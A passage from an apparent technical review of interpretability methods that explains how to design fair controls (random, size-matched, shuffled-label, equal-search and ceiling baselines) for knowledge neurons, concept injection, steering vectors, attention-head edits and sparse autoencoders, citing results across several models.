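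The evidence has to come from something the search did not optimise. Ernst and colleagues tested their neurons on inputs held out of the search, so a set that exploited accidents of the training examples would have done badly. A single fact can be rephrased, but it offers no new cases of this kind. Dai and colleagues required neurons to recur across phrasings, which removes many accidents, but they do not describe holding out any phrasings to test suppression and doubling. They used new sentences from the web to measure when the neurons respond, but not to test what effect the neurons have.

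A control could also repeat the search itself with a wrong target. We would find the neurons that most increase the probability of "Madrid" in the prompt about Ireland, and double their activations. If this raises "Madrid" as much as doubling the knowledge neurons raises "Dublin", attribution can find neurons that raise any word, whether or not the model associates it with the subject. The comparison should use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rather than percentage changes in probability, because an unlikely answer can gain 100% by going from 0.001 to 0.002, while one that starts at 0.80 can never gain more than 25%.

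## Concept injection and steering: matching the size of the control

In the experiments on facts, the model's answer to an ordinary question showed whether an intervention had worked. In *concept injection*, the experimenter instead adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asks the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what. The prompt never mentions bread, so a correct answer is hard to explain without the injection. But the added vector is also a large disturbance, which might make the model say "yes" for reasons unrelated to bread. The comparison run therefore has to disturb the model just as much without supplying the concept.

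### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment on several of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same request with other words. The subtraction removes whatever the requests have in common.

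In a new prompt, Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey multiplied the concept vector by a strength and added it at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply. Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word. The last condition matters because an injection can make a model write "bread", and the model could then infer the injection from its own text.

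Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with a strength of 2 at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. At much higher strengths, it produced garbled text or talked about the concept without answering the question.

The no-injection trials used the same prompt but left the activations unchanged. In 100 of these trials, the production models never claimed to detect a thought, which rules out the explanation that the prompt alone makes the model say yes. With 0 claims in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%.

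In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a case where this control changes the conclusion. The base version of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection, a higher rate than Opus's, but also in 42.3% of trials without one. The version Google trained further as an assistant gave no false reports in the same setting.

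Lindsey also tested whether the vectors make a model say "yes" to anything. He injected them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. In another variant, he invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention an injected concept such as bread without claiming to have noticed an injection, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, about the same rate as before.

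His random vectors show how much the size of a control matters. The model never detected them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked best for concepts. At that length, it detected 9 of 100. This figure measures only detection, because a random vector has no correct name, while the 20% for concepts also requires the model to name the concept correctly. At strength 4, the model detected concept vectors with their signs reversed about as often as the originals, but the words it gave for them followed no clear pattern. Detecting an injection is therefore weaker evidence about its content than naming the injected concept.

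### Noise of the same length

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) systematically compared concept injection with noise in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed it before asking about the injection. The text of that exchange was fixed in advance, so the model could not work out the concept from anything it had written. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next word.

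The control used random directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution, each rescaled to the length of the corresponding concept vector in every layer. The layers, strength and prompts stayed the same. Averaged over 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, the random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points. The concept vectors raised it by 21.1 points. The effect therefore does not come from adding any vector of that length.

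The exception was a prompt that gave a poetic passage about attention and then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. Injecting noise raised "yes" by 10.9 points on this prompt, compared with 45.1 for injecting concepts, so about a quarter of the apparent effect could come from disturbance alone. An average over many prompts can hide such a case, so the noise control should be run on every prompt that a claim depends on.

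Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also repeated Lindsey's test with unrelated questions. When the prompt described the injection accurately, answers to questions with obvious answers moved by less than 0.2 points. Answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, they moved more than answers to the question about the injection.

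Obvious questions are a weak control because a given change in the odds barely affects the probability of a nearly certain answer. With the most successful prompt asking about the injection, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 80. If "yes" starts at one in a million, the same change raises it only to 0.008%. A better control question would have about the same probability of "yes" before the injection as the question about the injection.

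In another test, the model had to identify the concept by giving its number in a shuffled list. A tendency to say "death" would not help it choose the right digit, so success can't be explained by the vector merely promoting its own word. With one prompt, reading the answer from a late layer gave the right number for "programming" 99.7% of the time, compared with an average of 43% over all nine concepts. But the model also tended to choose "programming" when the concept was something else, so the high score partly reflects a bias towards that answer.

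### Scoring an unrelated concept and replacing words

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) checked for favourite answers directly. They showed Gemma-3-27B a plain gray image and asked what it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and what the thought was. An answer counted as correct if its meaning, according to a separate text model, was closer to the injected concept than to any of the other 149 concepts tested. Gemma also had to report the injection and not describe the concept as part of the image.

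| Run or scoring | Result | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Concept injected | 34.7% correct | – |
| Same answers, scored against an unrelated concept | 0% correct | Favourite answers or lenient scoring |
| Random direction of the same relative length | 0% report an injection | Any disturbance of that size |
| No injection | 3 reports in 972 trials | Suggestion by the prompt |
| Concept injected, but the prompt asks for the first word that comes to mind | 3.3% name the concept | The vector simply promotes its word |

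The unrelated-concept control needs no new runs, because it scores the existing answers against an unrelated concept instead of the injected one. If the model often answered "apple" regardless of which concept was injected, or if the scoring accepted almost any noun, some answers would match the unrelated concept too.

The last row counted only exact spellings of the word. The main experiment scored 31.3% on that measure, so the same vector produced its word about nine times as often when the question was about injected thoughts. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, passed the noise control for detection. It reported an injection in 61.3% of trials with a concept injection, 9.3% with a random injection and none without an injection. But it named the concept less often when asked about injected thoughts (3.3% of trials) than when asked for the first word that came to mind (8.7%).

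The result of a noise control also depends on the injection site. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added concept vectors derived from text at the tokens that represent the image. At high strength, Gemma reported an injection in 50% of these trials and in 49% of trials with random directions, so its reports at that site gave no information about the concept.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared injected concepts with ordinary words. Their prompt listed ten words, and they added a concept vector at one of them. The model had to give the number of the affected word or answer "none". In a control run, they injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with the name of the concept.

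| Correct position, with labels 0 to 9 | Concept vector | Random vector | Word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Replacing the word tests whether the model is only picking out a word that does not belong. The low scores are evidence against that explanation, but weaker evidence if a new word does not stand out in such a list. Zou and colleagues caution that the test does not measure how well models detect odd words when asked to.

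The comparison with random vectors is biased in favour of the concepts. Zou and colleagues screened the models' English vocabulary, kept the 300 concepts that the models located best, and tested 100 of them on new word lists. They did not screen the random directions, and they chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors. A fairer control would screen thousands of random directions, keep the best, and test those on new lists. The gap is probably too wide to disappear with that control.

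### Why the strength setting is not the size

If a concept vector is ten times as long as a random vector, it may have a larger effect only because it is longer. Using the same strength setting for both does not solve this, because the setting multiplies each vector's existing length. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41, so the same strength setting adds a vector about twenty times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21.

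They get round this by defining the strength relative to the activation that is already there:

h ← h + α·|h|·v̂

Here v̂ is the concept vector rescaled to length 1, and |h| is the length of the residual stream at that token. With α = 0.2, the added vector is 20% as long as the stream. Zou and colleagues use the same formula with α between 3 and 6, so their added vectors are several times as long as the stream. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues use α = 0.2 and Macar and colleagues use α = 4 in the same layer of the same model, but Macar and colleagues multiply the unscaled concept vector by α. We cannot compare the two values without knowing the lengths of that vector and the residual stream.

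The same applies to the wrong-unit control for single neurons, which should match the size of the push and not only α.

### Why equal length is not equal disturbance

Vectors of the same length can disturb a network by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured such a difference in experiments that steer a model's behaviour with an added vector.

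They built their vectors by contrastive activation addition, a common method. It takes pairs of examples, one showing the desired behaviour and the other its opposite, subtracts the second example's activation from the first's, and averages the differences across pairs. Their examples described situations in which some behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, and the model chose one of these labels by answering A, B or C.

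Gao and colleagues then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If a vector represented "expected", it should have favoured whichever letter now meant "expected". But in one reassignment, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length, the preference for the target label's new letter fell by 0.33, while the preference for its old letter rose by 3.00 (measured as differences in log-probability). The steering vector had a much larger effect than the random vectors, but it mostly promoted a particular letter. Random vectors of equal length can rule out the explanation that any vector of that size would have the same effect, but they cannot identify which property of the steering vector is responsible.

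Most of this effect came from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues found the directions that most affect the choice between letters (at most 16 in each model) and split the steering vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The first part contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters.

Very little of a random noise vector lies along such directions. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B, one of their models, has 3,584 dimensions, and a random vector spreads its squared length evenly over them on average. Sixteen dimensions would therefore hold about 0.4% of it, compared with 15.4% for the steering vector. Although the two vectors are equally long, almost all of the noise lies in directions to which this choice is insensitive.

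A better match equalises the change in the model's output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give an approximation for small injections:

KL ≈ ½·c²·vᵀFv

In this formula, v is the direction, c is the strength, and F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 100 for a steering direction and 1 for a random direction of the same length. At equal strength, the steering direction disturbs the output 100 times as much by this measure. The random vector has to be ten times as long to match it.

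The experimenter should measure this divergence on prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. Matching on the target behaviour would tend to equalise the effect that the experiment is meant to compare.

### Three nulls for a steering vector

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied three such comparisons to steering vectors for seven behaviours in four language models. The behaviours included refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each comparison is a *null*, a set of directions that shows what effects to expect if the learned direction had no special role.

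For the equal-length null, Raj drew random directions and rescaled them to the length of the steering vector. For the shuffled-label null, he built a vector the same way as the steering vector but swapped the desired and opposite examples in each pair with probability one half. This keeps the examples and the method but scrambles what the vector should represent. For the equal-disruption null, he adjusted the strength of random directions until the KL divergence they caused on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours was within 10% of that caused by the steering vector.

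Before running the controls, Raj had fixed 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. For each combination, he drew 20 directions per null. The learned vectors changed the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. Pooling his results over the four models gives these figures:

| Null | Average change from the null directions | Share of the 109 settings where the learned vector beat the null's 97.5th percentile |
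|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.1 points | 96.3% |
| Equal disruption | 0.3 points | 84.4% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 72.5% |

The last column is more informative than the averages, which are close to zero for all three nulls. An average near zero can mean that every random direction has little effect, or that large effects in opposite directions cancel out. The learned vectors cleared the equal-length null almost everywhere, but more than a quarter of them did not clear the shuffled null. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 53.1% cleared it.

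Matching disruption instead of length also made the test harder to pass. In Mistral 7B, the share of settings that passed fell from 100% to 80%. Some settings therefore seem to have passed the equal-length comparison only because the random directions were too small.

### Why a shuffled control can resemble the real vector

A vector built from shuffled labels may still contain much of the concept. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all pairs have exactly the same difference d. Shuffling reverses some of the differences, so their average is d multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Unless the differences cancel exactly, rescaling this average to full length gives either d, the real vector, or −d, its exact reverse. The average effect over many shuffles is about zero, but half of the controls are identical to the real vector.

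Luo and colleagues measured how close real vectors come to this extreme. They built a vector against sycophancy in layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and compared it with 320 directions from each of three families: random directions, shuffled versions of the vector, and random directions within the eight dimensions in which the model's activations varied most. They adjusted all strengths to give about the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. The real vector shifted the score by 4.23.

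| Family of 320 directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that matched or beat the real vector | Cosine with the real vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector, which puts them within 60° of it. Among shuffled vectors, the effect rose closely with this cosine (a rank correlation of 0.94). The real vector failed the comparison with shuffled labels at the 1% level that Luo and colleagues had chosen in advance, but the four shuffled vectors that beat it were very similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

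The activations already show how severe this problem will be. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the direction of the average difference, the cosines between shuffled vectors and the real one have a standard deviation of roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. When every difference points the same way, A is 1, as in the extreme case. For this vector A was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily help, because the part along u and the rest of the shuffled average shrink at the same rate. In 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

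Luo and colleagues do not conclude that shuffling is invalid. The test is still fair if the two labels in each pair are interchangeable when there is no real effect. But failing the test does not show that the vector lacks the concept, and experimenters should report A and the cosines with the result. Raj's shuffled vectors had an average effect near zero and were often hard to outperform, the pattern that leftover alignment would produce.

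Reversing exactly half of the pairs, instead of deciding each by a coin toss, removes part of the problem. In the extreme case, the differences then cancel and nothing of d is left. Luo and colleagues used this balanced shuffle in a later experiment, reversing eight pairs in every block of 16. In that experiment, a vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed all the comparisons in both models they tested.

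The purely random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's. So a disturbance with no particular meaning made the model somewhat less sycophantic by this measure, and only the remaining 3.11 depends on the choice of direction. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, so its sign matters. In Lindsey's experiment, by contrast, reversed vectors were about as noticeable as the originals, as we would expect if the model were mainly detecting that something was unusual.

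### How many random directions are enough

A single random direction is a poor control because its effect may be far from typical. One in twenty of the random directions that Luo and colleagues tested had an effect of about 2.35 or more, roughly twice the average. An experimenter who drew one of these might dismiss a real effect of 2, while one who drew a direction with no effect might mistake a chance effect for a real one. Testing the same direction on more questions measures its effect more precisely but does not show how much the effect varies between directions.

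The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. If a learned vector beats all n random directions, its p-value is 1/(n + 1), the smallest possible. With Raj's 20 draws this is 4.8%, so he treats his percentile comparisons as descriptive. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 draws. They compared the vector with three families, so they had to multiply the smallest p-value by three, which gave 3/101, or about 3%. Even a vector that beat every draw would have missed their 1% threshold. They calculated that they needed at least 299 draws and used 320.

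### Testing the apparatus and the source

When an experimenter copies an activation from one run into another, the copying might cause the effect. For example, the code might write to the wrong layer or round the numbers too coarsely. *Self-injection* tests for this by copying a state from a run and writing it back into the same place in an identical run. The output should not change. If it does, the experiment has a fault that noise matching will not reveal.

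A *wrong-source* control uses the same procedure to copy in a state from an unrelated input. It is more realistic than noise because the network produces such states itself. Suppose that re-injecting a model's own state leaves its score unchanged, while injecting a state from the intended source run ruins it. This shows that the procedure itself is harmless, but if a state from an unrelated input ruins the score just as badly, the damage is not evidence of anything specific to the intended source.

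Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues investigated why Gemma rarely reported injected thoughts when a photograph was present. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the states of all 256 image tokens with states from a run on a neutral gray image. When the replacement began at layer 15, the model identified the injected concept in 33.3% of trials, almost the same as the 34.7% with a real gray image, so replacing that many states evidently did not damage its ability to report. When the replacement began at layer 25 or later, the rate was at most 2.7%, so the photograph had already had its effect by then.

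We can also swap parts of the injected vector. Macar and colleagues divided 500 concepts into those that Gemma often detected and those it seldom did, then found the line joining the average vectors of the two groups. If detection depended only on a vector's position along this line, replacing that component with one from the other group should reverse the result. In the often-detected group, the swap lowered the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. But keeping that component and replacing everything else lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%. Both parts of the vector therefore mattered, which counts against the idea that some concept vectors merely point in a direction that means "yes".

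The most informative swaps use two sources that predict different answers. In their ten-word task, Zou and colleagues found that one group of attention heads affects whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. They then took the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one word, and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually reported the position from the second run. When they instead took the first group's outputs from a run without an injection, the model mostly stopped reporting positions, even though the later heads still carried a position.

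## Truthfulness heads and random dictionaries: when the control works as well

A control of the right size is still unfair if the experimenter worked harder to make the favoured unit succeed. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, revisited a published experiment in which a few attention heads clearly outperformed random ones. When they searched for the best possible edit at each location, the random heads did as well as the favoured ones.

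### Sixteen heads out of 1,024

Inference-time intervention (ITI), a method published by Li, Patel and colleagues, aims to make a model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated it on Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. They used 60% for training and kept the rest for validation and testing.

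To choose heads for ITI, the experimenter records each head's output (128 numbers) after the model has read a question with a true or false answer. For each head, a simple classifier, or probe, is trained on these outputs to tell true answers from false ones. ITI edits the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, adding α·σ_h·u_h to the output of each head h throughout the reply. The direction u_h points from the head's average output for false answers to its average output for true ones, σ_h is how much the output normally varies along that direction, and α is a strength shared by all the edited heads.

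Wang and Veitch scored the replies for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, since a model that declines every question is truthful but useless. In each of 16 control runs, they drew 16 random heads, calculated u_h and σ_h in the same way, and tried a range of strengths. The probed heads scored much higher than the random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

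But ITI uses the same information to choose the heads and to edit them. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the direction from false to true answers in that head may be mostly noise. The random heads might therefore have failed because ITI edited them in poor directions, rather than because they were the wrong heads to edit.

### How to find the best edit

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit directly on the outcome, using 6,560 pairs of a truthful answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to a question x. Let π₀ be the original model's probabilities and π the edited model's. The edit has shifted the model's preference by

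D = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

Training adjusts the edit to minimise (D − 1/(2τ))², the IPO objective. With τ = 0.5, the target for D is 1, which corresponds to multiplying the ratio of the truthful answer's probability to the false answer's by about 2.7. The objective also penalises overshooting the target, which discourages needlessly large changes.

To confine the edit to chosen heads, they adapted LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small, simple change to a weight matrix. Let o be the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and let W_h be the weights that carry head h's output into the residual stream. The edit adds

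⟨a, o⟩ · Σ_h W_h·b_h

to the stream, where training sets the vectors a and b_h. Each b_h does the job of σ_h·u_h in ITI, and the product ⟨a, o⟩ sets the strength, which now varies with the input. Fixing b_h at zero for all other heads means that the edit writes only through the chosen ones. It is less local than it sounds, though, because a still reads the output of every head in the layer.

For comparison, Wang and Veitch also ran the fine-tuning with no restriction on the heads, which gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness.

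| Edit | 16 probed heads | 16 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | Clear improvement | Often no noticeable effect |
| Trained edit | About as good as fine-tuning without restriction | Often just as good |

The random heads in the two rows are the same, so only the edit had changed.

Sixteen heads might give the training a lot of freedom, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of the edits matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work, although a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 70 to 430.

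A likely explanation is that every head writes to the same residual stream, so the chosen head's own computation hardly matters. The training pairs supply the information about what a truthful answer looks like, and the head is only the place where the intervention adds it.

The probed heads kept a slight advantage on a multiple-choice measure, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers and does not use text the model generates. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have a special role in what the model "knows" rather than in what it generates, but they do not regard this as rigorous evidence.

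A trained edit to any one of the five heads alone is enough to change how truthfully the model answers, but this does not show that any of them represents truthfulness. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit shows only that one can change the behaviour from that location. They tested one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness may be unusually easy to change from many places because it affects how the model answers in general. A specific fact, such as the name of Obama's wife, might be harder to supply by editing an arbitrary head.

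Testing on new cases does not solve this problem, because an edit can generalise without its location being special. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song by one of the creators of a steering benchmark, warns that a powerful enough search will find directions for almost any target in a large network. It recommends checking that the result generalises, because structure found in random networks does not. But Wang and Veitch tested on held-out questions, and the random heads still did well.

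### What an equal search requires

A substituted unit is a fair control for the favoured unit only if the experimenter optimises both units' edits for the outcome, using the same training examples, number of adjustable parameters and range of settings. The ITI comparison shows that applying the same formula to both is not enough, because the formula may suit only the favoured unit.

Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads benefited from a higher learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and they used a rate 20 times as high for single heads as for all heads together. At the lower rate, single heads might have looked ineffective only because the training had barely changed them.

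If an experimenter picks the most effective of many heads, the control has to repeat that search with a wrong target, as with knowledge neurons. If the experimenter chose the head by its probe, before trying any edits, a typical random head is a reasonable comparison.

### Why a random neuron has less room to succeed

This lesson applies less strongly to setting a single neuron. The single-head edit has 4,224 trainable numbers (4,096 in a and 128 in b_h). An entity-cell injection has one adjustable number, the scale α, and Yona and colleagues tried nine values of it. The neuron's output vector is fixed, so the experimenter cannot change the direction of the injection.

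Suppose that one direction in Alpaca-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream makes answers truthful. A head can write in a 128-dimensional subspace, and if that subspace were random, the best direction in it would have a cosine of about √(128/4096) = 0.18 with the target. A random neuron can write along only one line, with a typical cosine of 1/√4096 = 0.016. Raising α lengthens the injected vector but does not bring it closer to the target direction. Real heads and neurons do not write in random directions, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

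*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used fitted directions to change one concept into another, and compared them with random directions of the same length, applied at the same strength without any further search. The random directions were much less successful in all four models.

A wrong entity cell therefore needs the same nine attempts as the correct one, but not thousands of trained parameters. Yona and colleagues did train a vector in an exploratory experiment, optimising it at the Obama cell's layer to change the answer about his spouse. A fair control for that experiment would optimise a vector at other layers too.

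### An earlier warning from fact editing

Researchers already had reason to doubt that successful edits reveal where a model stores information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared edit success with the measured location of 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising in which they added noise to the subject's input vectors, restored the original MLP outputs in five adjacent layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then used ROME to write a false answer into the weights of a single layer.

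The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and near zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if edits worked best where the fact is located. Over all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

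These percentages slightly exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when the edit had to restore the correct answer from the noisy name, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

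Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where a run carries information, and editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Both results can be correct, but a successful edit does not confirm where the information is carried. The evidence for knowledge neurons has the same problem.

Strong tracing effects can still coincide with successful editing in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but the relationship was much weaker in Dream (0.33). These correlations are across layers, whereas the earlier −0.13 is across facts at one layer, so the high figure for LLaDA does not contradict it.

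### Sparse autoencoders with random directions

The same question arises for the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Surkov and colleagues used to steer an image generator. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a model's activation x into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

x ≈ b + Σ_j z_j·d_j

Each feature j has a fixed direction d_j, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few features active at a time. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one meaningful concept, but the training objective does not require this.

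Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good benchmark scores depend on learning these directions. Their main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. In one control, they fixed all the directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a milder control, the *soft-frozen* decoder, they let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

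One of their tests was causal editing on *RAVEL*, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test works for an SAE. The experimenter encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", uses a trained mask to select features, copies their values from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. If the aim is to change only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

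The random dictionary gets the same search for features as the trained one, as a fair control should. With random directions, the dictionary scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained SAE.

Each score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others. If the model answered everything correctly beforehand, an edit with no effect would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, for a score of 0.5. Huang and colleagues found that replacing the whole activation at the name scored only about 0.40 in Llama2-7B, presumably because it also changed attributes that should have stayed the same. The random directions improved on 0.5 by only about a third to a half as much as the trained SAE did.

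Averages over three training runs, with about 160 features active at a time, show the same pattern and also a weakness of the test:

| Causal editing score | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Random directions | 0.554 | 0.493 | 0.491 |

In the last two columns, even the trained SAE barely improves on doing nothing, so the small gaps there are not evidence that random directions are nearly as good.

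The soft-frozen result at layer 12 is more serious because those directions performed as well as the trained ones, although they were not really random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point, which is enough to push noticeably towards that concept. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a tighter limit of 0.95, which reduces that maximum to 0.31, and the score fell only to 0.681. So directions that point mostly at random can support fairly precise edits when a trained mask combines them.

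This does not show that trained SAEs find nothing real, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. They tested feature recovery more directly on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

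*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a control that randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on these random models had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models.

### Can autoencoder features still steer a model?

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs. It responded to AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines had beaten SAE features at getting a model to include a chosen concept in its text. A language model rates each text on fluency, whether it follows the instruction and whether it includes the concept.

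Jørgensen and Hansen thought the features had poor labels. To improve the labels, they compared when each feature was active with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site. They also chose a separate strength for each feature from 20 values, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features. With these changes, steering Gemma-2-9b-it with SAE features came close to AxBench's LoRA baseline for several sites, but was still less effective than asking for the concept in the prompt.

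This is consistent with the sanity checks. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some well-chosen features are useful for steering, while Korznikov and colleagues show that high scores on certain tests do not establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate claims and note that a feature can be useful for control even if the explanation of how it works is wrong.

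The two papers are somewhat at odds over how to interpret a successful edit, because Jørgensen and Hansen also take successful steering to confirm a feature's label. Their experiment supports this better than the test with Paris and Tokyo would, because they steer with one feature at a time, so the search can choose a direction and a strength but cannot combine many directions. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given concept would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. They also found that features chosen by their method steered better than randomly chosen ones when both kept their original labels, even without the part of the method that predicts a feature's effect on the output.

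Those randomly chosen features still came from a trained SAE. A stricter control would repeat the whole procedure, including matching features with tags and choosing a strength for each, on an SAE with random directions. If the best random features steered as well as the trained ones, successful steering would no longer support the labels. The geometry suggests that fully random directions would do badly, but soft-frozen ones could be a much stronger control.

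## Learned directions that do more than the whole state: the ceiling control

The controls so far set a floor, because an injection has to do better than no injection, a random vector or another concept's unit. We also need a ceiling, which we get by copying the complete state from a run that contains the concept. If an injection moves the answer further than the complete state does, the excess is an effect the network doesn't normally produce at that place.

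### The whole state and one direction in it

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used this ceiling to examine directions that experimenters find by training. Their running example is a pair of film reviews given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small relative of the entity-cell model. The base input is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source input has "vile" and "hated" in place of "sweet" and "cherished". They measure the answer by its log odds,

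z = log[P("terrible") / P("great")]

The *total effect* T is the change in z when the source input replaces the base input. If z goes from −3 to 3, T is 6, and an intervention that raises z by 3 has an effect of 0.5 T.

In *whole-state patching*, the experimenter runs the base input but replaces the whole residual stream vector at one layer and token with the vector from the source run. G is the resulting change in z. This method involves no training and no choice of direction or strength, so G measures the effect that the network itself transmits through that location. At the *readout*, the last layer's output at the last token, G is exactly equal to T, because the network computes its answer from that vector alone. Elsewhere G is usually smaller, because the other tokens still carry information about the original review.

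Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), copies only part of the state. Let Δ be the source vector minus the base vector h, and let d be a direction of length 1. The one-directional version replaces h with

h + (d·Δ)·d

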